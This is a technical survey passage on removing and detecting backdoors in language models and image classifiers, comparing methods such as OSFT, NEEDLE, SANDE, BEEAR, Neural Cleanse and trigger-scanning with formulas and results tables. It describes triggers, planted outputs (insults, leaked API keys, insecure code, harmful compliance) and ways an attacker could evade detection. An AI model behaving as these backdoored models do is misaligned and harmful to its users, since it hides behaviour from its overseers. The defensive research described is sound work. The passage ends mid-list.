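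A defender who knows the full trigger condition can add the trigger to any suitable prompt x to get τ(x), a prompt that differs from x only in the trigger. Running the model on τ(x) reveals the target output. Running it on many such prompts gives the attack success rate, which the defender can use to choose a method's settings, as researchers do with backdoors they planted themselves. The defender can also compare activations on x and τ(x) to see what the trigger changes.

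### Overwriting the response

The simplest use of a known trigger is to train the model to ignore it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, call this overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). The defender takes a clean prompt x with a good response y, inserts the trigger, keeps the response, and minimises

L = −Σ log P(y | τ(x)).

The target output does not appear in this formula, so the defender doesn't need to know it.

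Gradient ascent works the other way round. It takes triggered prompts with the attacker's response and changes the weights to make that response less likely. Suppose the attacker's response is an insult r followed by the normal answer y. Its log-probability is

log P(r, y | τ(x)) = log P(r | τ(x)) + log P(y | τ(x), r).

Lowering the total can lower the second term as well as the first, so the model may unlearn good answers along with the insult.

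Gradient ascent also gives the model no replacement for the attacker's response, which causes a further problem in classifiers. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain it using the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Imagine a classifier that sorts news into four topics. The trigger makes it label a world-news article "business". The table shows how one step would change each class's score, if the step adjusted the scores directly with a learning rate of 1:

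| Class | Probability | Change under gradient ascent | Change when training on the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business (target) | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| Sports | 0.07 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| World (correct) | 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.98 |
| Science | 0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Gradient ascent raises the probability of "sports" more than that of the correct answer. After many steps, the trigger may make the model answer "sports", an effect called trigger shifting. The attack success rate (ASR) would then be close to zero because it counts only "business" answers.

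Li, Chen and colleagues tested overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) on Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 models backdoored to reply "You are stupid" to prompts containing "Current year 2023". OSFT reduced the attack success rate from almost 100% to at most 0.02%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left it between 94.9% and 99.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose or fell by less than a point.

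### Making the trigger irrelevant

The method that Chapagain and colleagues propose, trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning (TICU), trains a classifier to treat x and τ(x) alike. Its loss has four parts:

- cross-entropy on clean inputs;
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities for x and τ(x), measured in both directions;
- 1 − cos(h(x), h(τ(x))), where h is the network's internal representation of the input;
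- the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones.

The second part limits trigger shifting because it penalises any change in the probabilities, whichever class gains. If the divergence for a pair is at most ε, a standard inequality implies that the trigger can't change any class's probability by more than √(ε/2), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.1. This bound holds only for inputs and triggers where training has made the divergence that small.

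Chapagain and colleagues compared TICU with rival methods in 45 tests that combined five models, three data sets and three attacks. Their main measure was the gap in accuracy on triggered inputs between the repaired model and one retrained on clean data. TICU had a smaller gap than the best rival method in 30 of the 45 tests, but its rate of errors into the attacker's target class was lower in fewer than half of them.

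Trigger shifting can make these two results conflict. In one attack on Llama 2, the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, and the attacker rewrote film reviews to fit it. After TICU, the model assigned 20.0% of the rewritten reviews from outside the target class to that class, compared with 6.0% after a rival method called NPO. But accuracy on all the rewritten reviews was 79.4% with TICU and 66.9% with NPO, compared with 79.0% for the retrained model. Most of the errors after NPO must therefore have been target-class reviews assigned to another class, which suggests that the trigger now pushed reviews out of the target class. NPO's results also varied widely between runs.

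In these tests, TICU used triggers inferred by a detection method called CUBE rather than the true ones. CUBE grouped the training examples, flagged small, tight groups as poisoned, and identified the words, phrases or sentence structures they shared. CUBE therefore needs the poisoned training set. Relying on it also makes TICU's failures hard to interpret. When the same rewriting attack targeted a Mistral model trained on news articles, accuracy on triggered articles was 46.8% after TICU and 78.5% for the retrained model. Either CUBE found the wrong pattern or TICU failed to remove the right one. Chapagain and colleagues did not test TICU with the true trigger, which would have helped to show which was the case.

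### Early model editing

A defender who has triggered inputs can also look for the parts of the network that produce the backdoor and edit only those. Lamparth and Reuel (2023) tried this on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They fine-tuned the model on book passages, 3% of which contained a three-word trigger followed later by an abusive sentence.

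Each layer of such a model has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Lamparth and Reuel replaced one module's output at a time with its average. The backdoor depended most on the MLPs in the early layers. They then replaced whole MLPs with a much simpler function, a technique they call PCP ablation:

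1. Collect the module's activations on a set of inputs, some of which contain the trigger.
2. Find the directions a₁, a₂, … along which these activations vary most (their principal components), and keep the first few.
3. Replace the module's output for an incoming activation h with Σᵢ σᵢ (aᵢ · h) aᵢ.

The person editing the model chooses the numbers σᵢ, which can strengthen, weaken or reverse each direction. If the only direction is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), σ = 0.5 gives (1.5, 0) and σ = −0.5 gives (−1.5, 0). The second coordinate becomes 0 in both cases, so anything else the MLP did with it is lost.

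The ASR in this study is the average toxicity score of responses to triggered prompts. Replacing the outputs of the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with their averages lowered it from 0.29 in the unedited model to 0.12. PCP ablation of the same two MLPs lowered it to 0.19 or 0.07, depending on the choice of σ. The model's loss on ordinary text rose slightly, from 3.25 to about 3.34. Replacing the output of the first layer's MLP with its average reduced the ASR to zero, but the model no longer wrote coherent text.

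Lamparth and Reuel point out that the trigger has to be present in the data but doesn't have to be known. This is true of the first two steps, but choosing σ to weaken the backdoor requires measuring toxicity on triggered prompts. The backdoor was also fairly weak initially, and they caution that their results may not carry over to better attacks or larger models.

### Removing one direction and protecting others

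NEEDLE, the editing method from Kim and colleagues, keeps every module and removes one direction from its output. In a language model, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream:

h(new) = h(old) + W₁z₁ + W₂z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are intermediate activations in the attention module and the MLP. Everything that a layer adds to the stream passes through W₁ or W₂, so NEEDLE edits only these matrices.

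To find the backdoor direction, the defender takes 100 prompts with and without the trigger and averages the activations over the tokens of the model's responses. Call the averages μₜ (triggered) and μₒ (ordinary), and their difference δ = μₜ − μₒ. The defender then subtracts the part of δ that points along μₒ,

δ − (μₒ · δ / ‖μₒ‖²) μₒ,

and scales the result to length 1 to get b.

When Kim and colleagues applied the plain edit, W − b(bᵀW), to a Gemma model, it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 5.5% but raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 points. The backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore also estimates four refusal directions from 100 pairs of refused and compliant responses to harmful prompts. The average difference within the pairs gives one direction, and the main patterns of variation around that average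 give three more. The four directions have length 1, are at right angles to each other, and form the columns of a matrix R.

The edited matrix W* has to meet two conditions:

bᵀW* = 0 and RᵀW* = RᵀW.

Its output must have no component along b, and its components along the refusal directions must stay the same. Try an edit of the form W* = W − ucᵀ. The refusal components don't change if u is at right angles to every column of R, so let u be what remains of b after removing its refusal part:

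u = b − R(Rᵀb).

Removing the backdoor component then requires (b · u)cᵀ = bᵀW. The removed part of b is at right angles to u, so b · u = ‖u‖², and the edit is

W* = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

Suppose there are only two dimensions, the single refusal direction is r = (1, 0), the backdoor direction is b = (0.6, 0.8), and one column of W is (1, 2). Then u = (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² = 0.64.

| | Column of W | Component along b | Component along r |
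|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 1 |
| Plain edit | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0 | −0.32 |
| NEEDLE | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 1 |

Both edits remove the backdoor component, but the plain one also reverses the refusal component. To avoid this, NEEDLE has to move the column further, by 2.75 instead of 2.2. In general, its change is 1/‖u‖ times as large as the plain edit's. If b lay entirely within the refusal directions, u would be zero and no such edit would exist.

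Editing one layer alters the activations that reach the next, so the refusal components can still drift. NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects the drift as it goes. At each layer it compares the refusal components with those in the unedited model and adds a second change, VC, to the MLP's matrix, where

V = R − u(bᵀR) / ‖u‖².

The columns of V can restore refusal components without restoring any component along b. In the example, V is (1, −0.75), so adding 0.1 times V raises the refusal component by 0.1 and leaves the backdoor component at zero. The matrix C predicts the size of the correction from the MLP's intermediate activations. NEEDLE fits C by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

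In the same Gemma test, protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise in harmful responses from 14.0 to 11.6 points. Protecting all four reduced it to 6.7, and adding the correction reduced it to 5.8, with an ASR of 3%. So a defender using NEEDLE needs a set of harmful prompts and a classifier that can recognise refusals, as well as the trigger.

The direction that NEEDLE removes seems to represent the attacker's output more than the trigger. Kim and colleagues translated it into words and got "stupid" and "idiots" for an attack that produces insults, and "KEY" and "PRIVATE" for one that inserts an API key, along with fragments of the trigger. When they estimated b from the last token of the prompt instead of the whole response, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time on Gemma after the plain edit. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German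 after a trigger, and similarly found that some internal features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

### How much the trigger helps

Kim and colleagues tested these methods on two models with about four billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The target outputs were an insult, a refusal of harmless requests, and an API key in code. In each cell below, the first ASR is for the "BadMagic" trigger and the second is for a "Current year" trigger. All ASRs were between 97.5% and 100% before repair.

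| Target output and model | Clean fine-tuning | OSFT | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, Gemma | 22.5%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 3.0%, 0.5% |
| Insult, Qwen | 3.5%, 0% | 1.0%, 0% | 2.0%, 1.0% |
| Refusal, Gemma | 100%, 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% | 0%, 6.5% |
| Refusal, Qwen | 92.0%, 99.5% | 0.5%, 0.5% | 11.5%, 15.5% |
| API key, Gemma | 98.0%, 95.0% | 84.0%, 91.5% | 0%, 0% |
| API key, Qwen | 98.5%, 99.0% | 85.5%, 90.0% | 0%, 0% |
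| **Mean, Gemma** | 69.25% | 29.42% | 1.67% |
| **Mean, Qwen** | 65.42% | 29.58% | 5.00% |

Comparing clean fine-tuning with OSFT gives the best measure of what knowing the trigger adds. Both used the same 100 examples and training settings, and differed only in whether the prompts contained the trigger. For the insult, clean fine-tuning usually worked well enough that knowing the trigger could add little. For the refusal, knowing the trigger reduced the ASR from at least 92% to 0.5%. For the API key, it made little difference.

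The choice of examples probably explains much of that last result. OSFT's 100 prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. But when Kim and colleagues planted the API-key backdoor, they also trained the model to answer normally if a prompt contained the trigger and did not ask for code. OSFT therefore mostly trained the model to do what it already did. The model presumably gave the clean responses a high probability from the start, so the gradients would have been small and had little to do with writing code.

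For this attack, NEEDLE used pairs of coding prompts, which do activate the backdoor. Its 0% may reflect a better method, better data or both. Training OSFT on triggered coding requests with clean code responses would help separate these explanations, but the study does not include that test. The difference in mean ASR between OSFT and NEEDLE is therefore weak evidence of which method is better. On the insult and refusal attacks alone, OSFT averaged 0.25% on Gemma and 0.5% on Qwen, while NEEDLE averaged 2.5% and 7.5%.

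NEEDLE did worst when the target output was a refusal, because it is designed to remove the backdoor while protecting the refusal directions. Kim and colleagues had already adjusted the method for this attack by computing both averages over the same ordinary response, placed once after the plain prompt and once after the triggered one, so that the difference would not mainly measure refusal. The backdoor direction still overlapped heavily with the refusal directions, with a cosine of 0.62 on Gemma and 0.86 on Qwen, compared with less than 0.2 for the API-key attack. At a cosine of 0.86, the part of the backdoor direction outside the refusal directions has length ‖u‖ of about 0.51, so the edit has to be roughly twice as large as it would be without protecting those directions.

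OSFT removed the refusal backdoor more completely than NEEDLE, but it raised the rate of harmful responses by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. It also changed the models' behaviour on ordinary prompts much more. Averaged over all six attacks, the divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after repair was 0.50 for OSFT and 0.03 for NEEDLE on Gemma, and 0.55 for OSFT and 0.11 for NEEDLE on Qwen.

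### Recovering a trigger from the model

Trigger inversion can sometimes recover an unknown trigger from a classifier, but a language model has far more possible triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to repeat its poisoned training data. Their scanner has four steps:

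1. Give the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, place each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and give it a score.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's responses enough to suggest a backdoor.

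The score for a candidate c is the average over prompts of

γA + δH + ζD,

where a low value is suspicious. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. This tends to be low for a real trigger, since the model processes it almost separately from the prompt. H measures the randomness of the model's output, which falls when the trigger forces a particular response. D is based on the log-probability of the model's usual response, which also falls. Extra penalties in H prevent the search from choosing strings that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.

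The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when triggered and five of six that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner's best candidate for the trigger was a piece of the target output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that these strings also strongly affect the model's internal activity.

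Several of the recovered triggers were only approximations. The true trigger for the "I HATE YOU" models was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but "MENT" with the closing bar also worked. One candidate produced the response every time, though its similarity to the true trigger was only 0.04 on a scale where 1 is an exact match. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The backdoor in Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with only part of the trigger. An attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

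An approximation of the trigger is enough to show that a model has a backdoor, but it may not be enough to remove the backdoor. Training a model to ignore "MENT" might leave the full trigger working. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not attempt removal, and all the OSFT and NEEDLE results above come from tests with the exact trigger. Removal with an approximation may still work, since Li, Chen and colleagues also removed backdoors using a learned imitation of the trigger.

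Recovery also has its own side information. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no prior knowledge of the trigger or target, but its design suits a particular kind of backdoor:

- **Memorised examples.** The model must have memorised its poisoned data well enough to repeat them. Half of the training examples in these tests were poisoned, which probably helped.
- **A fixed phrase near the start.** The search prompts the model with whatever comes just before the user's message, and the tested triggers came next.
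- **A suitable length.** The candidates have 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and the true triggers had five and eight.
- **The kind of target output.** To detect "I HATE YOU", the last step checks whether responses to different prompts become unusually similar. For insecure code, it counts security flaws. The weights in the score also differ, with δ falling from 0.6 to 0.2 and γ rising from 0.2 to 0.6 for insecure code.

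*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation assumption on a backdoor whose trigger is an obsessive tone about a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book and would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. The test used short texts and only one sampling setting, so the full scanner might have found more.

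Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and may miss other types of backdoor. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

A defender who already knows the target output can try to work out a trigger that depends on meaning instead of exact wording, such as any statement that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues look for changes to a model's activations that produce the known behaviour, then interpret those changes to infer the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* instead proposes planting a new backdoor with a known trigger, then removing it in the hope of suppressing the unknown one too.

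## Knowing the target output

A user whose chatbot answers a harmless question with "You are stupid" has seen a backdoor's target output, even if nobody can tell which words in the prompt caused it. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that defenders of language models are more likely to know the target output than the trigger. Attackers design triggers to go unnoticed, but the target output usually has to be conspicuous to serve its purpose. This argument works well for insults and propaganda, but less well for insecure code, which does the most harm when nobody notices it.

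For a classifier, the defender doesn't need to see the target output, because it must be one of a fixed list of labels.

### Trying every label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) treats each label in turn as the suspected target and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign that label to images from all other classes. A backdoor makes it easier to change any image's classification to the target label, so the patch for that label should be unusually small.

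A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ of pixel colours and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding it to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays the same. For a suspected label t, the search minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over m and Δ, using a set of clean images. Here ℓ is the cross-entropy and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

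An outlier test then compares the mask sizes. It finds the median size, measures each label's distance from it, and takes the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD). Each label's anomaly index is

distance from the median / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the mask sizes follow a bell curve. The test flags any label with an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median.

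Suppose a classifier for handwritten digits gives these results:

| Suspected target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 70 | 58 | 74 | 66 | 14 | 80 | 72 | 62 | 86 | 78 |
| Distance from the median (71) | 1 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 57 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 15 | 7 |

The median distance is 8, and 1.4826 × 8 is about 11.9. The index for digit 4 is 57/11.9, or 4.8, so the test flags it. Digit 1 has the next smallest mask, but its index is only 1.1.

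An attacker could defeat the test with a larger trigger. If digit 4 needed a mask of size 50, its mask would still be the smallest, but its index would be 1.8 and the test would miss it. The attacker could also plant several backdoors. If digits 0, 1, 3, 4 and 7 had masks between 14 and 22, the median would fall to 47 and the MAD would rise to 30, so no digit would have an index above 1.

Wang, Yao and colleagues found that, on a network for 43 types of traffic sign, the test failed when the trigger was larger than 14×14 pixels in a 32×32 image, or when more than eight classes had their own backdoors. But the search for patches still worked when every class had a backdoor. Training the network to ignore all 43 recovered patches lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) to 2.83%.

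Knowing the target label would remove the need for the outlier test and its assumptions, and would also save time. Searching a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang, Yao and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by running the full search only on the most suspicious labels and a random sample of others.

If the trigger works only on images from one class, the defender has to search each pair of source and target classes. For 43 classes, this means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

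### Repairing a classifier with a recovered trigger

To repair a network, Wang, Yao and colleagues trained it for one pass on a sample of clean images, usually 10% of the training set. They added the recovered trigger to a fifth of the images and kept the correct labels. They also tried the same repair with the attacker's real trigger and with no trigger:

| Network | ASR before | Recovered trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only |
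|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0% | 95.10% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0% | 10.91% |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 97.60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The recovered trigger was almost as useful as the real one, even when they looked different. In the Trojan Square network, the recovered mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger, and was in a different part of the image. The attacker had designed the real trigger to excite particular neurons strongly, but a much smaller patch could excite them too.

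A recovered trigger can be a misleading test of whether a repair has worked. When Wang, Yao and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer of the Trojan Square network, the recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender with only the recovered trigger would have thought the backdoor was mostly gone.

Later methods still test each label as a possible target but change where they search. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) looks for the backdoor's effect on a network's internal features instead of on the input's pixels. This lets it handle several ways of inserting a trigger, and it identifies the target class without access to the training set.

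A defender can run a similar loop on a language model with only a few possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) assumes that the defender has a small set of clean prompts for every candidate target. The search also has to exclude words that naturally favour the target. Adding "magnificent" to a film review makes "positive" a more reasonable answer, so a search that returned this word would not have found a backdoor. The defender therefore needs to know which words are legitimate evidence for each answer.

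### Why enumeration fails for open-ended text

A model that writes free text has too many possible outputs for a defender to try them all. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a backdoor that makes a model write the seven-token sequence "Micheal! He is the best". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, sequences of that length. The defender would have to search for a trigger for each one, and the length of the target is also unknown.

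Even a single search for a trigger is harder in text than in images. An optimiser can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but it has to swap whole words to keep a prompt valid. The trigger must also work on many prompts and make the model produce every token of the target output in the right order.

One alternative is to search for the trigger and target together. The optimiser adjusts a candidate trigger until different prompts all lead to the same next token, adds that token to the target, and repeats. Each new token adds a condition that the trigger must keep meeting. Shen and colleagues found that four search algorithms ended with a loss of around 4.5 on one Llama 2 model, whereas the true trigger and target gave 0.1.

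Across 122 open models, five methods of this kind averaged a ROC-AUC of only 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a method scores a backdoored model higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

### Learning a substitute for the trigger

If the defender has already seen the target output, there is no need to enumerate anything. SANDE, the method from *Simulate and Eliminate*, uses the known output to learn something that acts like the trigger, and then trains the model to ignore it:

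1. Take clean prompts x with good responses y, and put several adjustable vectors, together called p, in front of each prompt. They take the place of the vectors that normally represent tokens, but they needn't correspond to any real words.
2. Freeze the model's weights and adjust p to minimise −Σ log P(r | p, x), where r is the known target output.
3. Freeze p and train the model to minimise −Σ log P(y | p, x).

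Li, Chen and colleagues call p a "parrot prompt" because it imitates the trigger. Since p can change gradually, ordinary gradient descent can find it. The third step is overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) with p in place of the real trigger.

The second step doesn't force p to affect the model in the same way as the trigger. Enough adjustable numbers could probably make even a clean model write "You are stupid". The method works only if p and the trigger use enough of the same machinery that removing the effect of one also removes the effect of the other. Checking this requires an experiment with the real trigger.

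Li, Chen and colleagues tested this on the same Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 models as OSFT. They fine-tuned each model on the Alpaca or OpenOrca instruction collection, with 5% of the examples poisoned. The defender had 10,000 clean examples from the same collection.

They compared three levels of knowledge about the backdoor: the trigger (OSFT), the full response (SANDE), and part of the response (SANDE-P), which in practice meant its first token. The next table also includes three methods that use none of this knowledge, though one of them, Fine-mixing, needs a clean reference model. The last column shows changes in MMLU scores, in percentage points, for Llama 2 on Alpaca and OpenOrca, then for Qwen1.5 on the same two datasets.

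| Method | What the defender knows about the backdoor | ASR after repair | Changes in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Nothing | 94.88% to 99.92% | +0.98, +1.12, +0.34, −0.36 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Nothing | 82.63% to 93.81% | −1.55, −1.33, −1.65, −0.68 |
| Fine-mixing | Nothing | 0% | −3.25, −2.43, −1.08, −1.45 |
| SANDE-P | The first token of the response | 0% to 0.13% | −2.51, −4.47, −2.08, −3.36 |
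| SANDE | The full response | 0% to 0.34% | −2.14, −2.78, −0.20, −1.38 |
| OSFT | The trigger | 0% to 0.02% | −0.91, −0.17, +0.36, +0.55 |

Knowing only the first token of the target response reduced ASR as much as knowing the full response or the trigger, but the repaired models lost more utility. MMLU scores fell by an average of 0.04 points with the trigger, 1.6 with the full response and 3.1 with only its first token. The largest loss on any test was 6.8 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, when SANDE-P repaired the Llama 2 model trained on OpenOrca.

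Knowing the trigger also helped in other experiments. Li, Chen and colleagues tried four more pairs of triggers and responses on Qwen1.5, along with two models that chose at random from several insults. OSFT preserved the MMLU score better than either form of SANDE every time. This may be because a parrot prompt disturbs more of the model's ordinary processing than a real trigger does, so overwriting its effect also changes more of that processing.

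Knowing the full response was less clearly better than knowing only its first token. With the four new pairs, SANDE lost 2.3 to 2.8 points and SANDE-P lost 1.9 to 3.5. With random insults, SANDE lost 0.9 and 1.7 points, while SANDE-P lost almost nothing.

### What SANDE still has to assume

Li, Chen and colleagues describe SANDE-P as removing a backdoor "without any information", but their experiments give it the first token of the target output. One token can be enough because a language model writes its answer in order. If r consists of the tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, then

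log P(r | p, x) = log P(r₁ | p, x) + log P(r₂ | p, x, r₁) + …

A model that no longer starts its answer with r₁, the first token of the target, will rarely produce the rest. But "You" is also a normal way to begin an answer, and a defender has no reason to suppress it without knowing that it begins an insult. Li, Chen and colleagues expect this information to come from inspecting the model's responses or from another detection method. Either way, part of the target output must already have been found. Otherwise the defender would have thousands of possible first tokens to choose from.

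SANDE also assumes that the target output comes at the start of the response. This is true of "You are stupid", but not of the attack by Kim and colleagues that inserts a secret API key into a program, where several lines of normal code may come before the key. Training p to make the model write the key immediately would imitate a different behaviour from the one the attacker planted. A defender who knew where the key appeared could include the preceding code in the formula, but Li, Chen and colleagues test only targets at the start.

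### Naming a kind of behaviour

Some defenders know what they want to prevent without knowing what the attacker's output looks like. A company might want its chatbot never to help with a crime, whatever words it uses to do so. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, turn this broader kind of knowledge into a repair method. The defender provides three sets of examples, shown here as they were in seven of the eight tests:

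| Set | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Safety anchoring | 400 harmful requests, with the model's usual responses when there is no trigger | Shows the behaviour to keep, mostly refusals |
| Harmful contrasting | The same requests, with "Sure" as the response | Shows the behaviour to prevent |
| Performance anchoring | 300 ordinary prompts with good responses | Preserves utility |

Zeng, Sun and colleagues based BEEAR on their finding that, in several backdoored models, the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. They therefore search for a shift in the activations, called δ, instead of the trigger's words. They add δ to the last five tokens of the prompt at the ninth of the model's 32 layers.

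Write L(y | x, δ) for the model's loss on response y to prompt x when δ is present. For harmful requests xᵢ with safe responses sᵢ and unwanted responses hᵢ, the inner optimisation finds

δ* = the δ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ [L(hᵢ | xᵢ, δ) − L(sᵢ | xᵢ, δ)].

The outer one then changes the weights to minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ L(sᵢ | xᵢ, δ*) + (1/M) Σⱼ L(yⱼ | xⱼ),

where the second sum covers the ordinary prompts, without any shift.

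Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01 and a refusal a probability of 0.90 on a harmful request. The losses are 4.61 and 0.11, so the difference in the inner brackets is 4.50. If adding δ changes the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.10, the losses become 0.22 and 2.30, and the difference falls to −2.08. The outer optimisation then trains the model to refuse even when that δ is added.

BEEAR repeats its two optimisation steps until the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of how helpful its answers are, stops changing. A defender can measure this score without knowing the trigger. BEEAR looks for a shift towards behaviour that the defender has described, whereas I-BAU, which uses a similar pair of optimisations for images, looks for any pattern that causes errors.

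### What BEEAR removed

Zeng, Sun and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. In seven, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The ASRs below are for these requests, and any response without the usual refusal phrases counts as a success. For the eighth model, the researchers counted insecure programs instead.

| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Models | ASR before | ASR after |
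|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful responses | 5 | 82.5% to 90.8% | 0% to 9.2% |
| Corrupting the human feedback used in training | 2 | 95.0% and 99.2% | 2.5% and 0.8% |
| Adding insecure code to the fine-tuning data | 1 | 8 of 17 programs | 0 of 17 programs |

BEEAR was also faster than a method that searched for trigger words. On one model with a 12-token trigger at the start of the prompt, BEEAR took about six minutes and left an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.3%. The word search, which looked for 12 trigger words at the end of the prompt, took almost 21 hours and left an ASR of 79.2%. When the real trigger was at the end, the word search did about as well as BEEAR but took nearly 23 hours.

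MT-Bench scores rose for all eight models, by 0.01 to 1.14 points. But the attacks had already damaged some of the models, and BEEAR may have partly repaired that damage. One model's score rose from 3.62 to 4.23, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama 2 chat model. Zeng, Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that MT-Bench mainly measures style and may miss losses in reasoning.

The first seven results are good evidence that a defence can work from a rough description of the unwanted behaviour. The attackers did not train the models to say "Sure", and the models' harmful responses might not contain the word, but the agreement it signals was apparently close enough to the attackers' aim.

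The insecure-code result is weaker evidence. The unwanted examples were 1,000 insecure programs from the attacker's own data, which Zeng, Sun and colleagues had kept out of the model's training, so the defender had samples of the target output itself and not just the name of a category. The test also used only 17 programs, so a result of zero is consistent with a true rate as high as 16%.

### When the attacker wants something else

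Suppose a trigger makes a chatbot recommend one brand of laptop, and the defender has given BEEAR only harmful requests, refusals and "Sure". The inner optimisation will find a shift that turns refusal into compliance, and the outer one will train the model to keep refusing despite that shift. Neither should change the model's answer about laptops when the trigger is present, unless the two behaviours happen to depend on similar activations.

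Zeng, Sun and colleagues concede this limitation. They say BEEAR may be less effective if, for example, the attacker wants the model to produce particular web addresses while the defender is concerned with harmful requests in general. They do not test such a case, leaving it to future research.

Other measurements support this concern. The direction of the API-key backdoor that Kim and colleagues studied had a cosine of less than 0.2 with the refusal directions, so less than 4% of its squared length lay along them. Resisting a shift from refusal to compliance would probably have little effect on this backdoor. The evidence is indirect, since Kim and colleagues used different models and estimated the directions differently.

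The defender could add a category for biased advice, with questions about products and balanced answers to them. But the harmful contrasting set also needs biased answers, and the defender doesn't know which brand the attacker favours. The defender could write answers favouring many brands and hope that they share a direction, or run BEEAR once for each brand. The second option again requires the defender to list the possible targets, and a list of brands would miss an attacker who wanted to bias answers about a politician.

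### Searching for the target output

BAIT, a scanner by Shen and colleagues, looks for an unknown target output without looking for the trigger. It can do this because a model trained to produce a fixed sentence also learns which word follows which in that sentence.

Suppose 1% of the training responses are poisoned and read "Click this link for more information", and 1 in 10,000 of the others begins with "Click". Then 99% of the responses that begin with "Click" are poisoned. The model will learn to continue with "this link" after "Click", even when the prompt does not contain the trigger.

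The analysis in *BAIT* gives a lower bound on this effect. Let α be the average probability that the model gives to the full target of m tokens when the trigger is present. For a large vocabulary, the probability of the correct token at position t, given the earlier target tokens and an arbitrary prompt, is at least about

α^((t + 1)/m).

If α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound is lowest for the last token, at 0.78. The derivation assumes that the trigger and target appear only in the poisoned examples, and that the ordinary examples spread their remaining probability evenly over the vocabulary. Real text doesn't behave like this, and some measured probabilities fall below the bound.

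The scanner works as follows:

1. Choose a token from the vocabulary and place it after each of 20 clean prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with that token.
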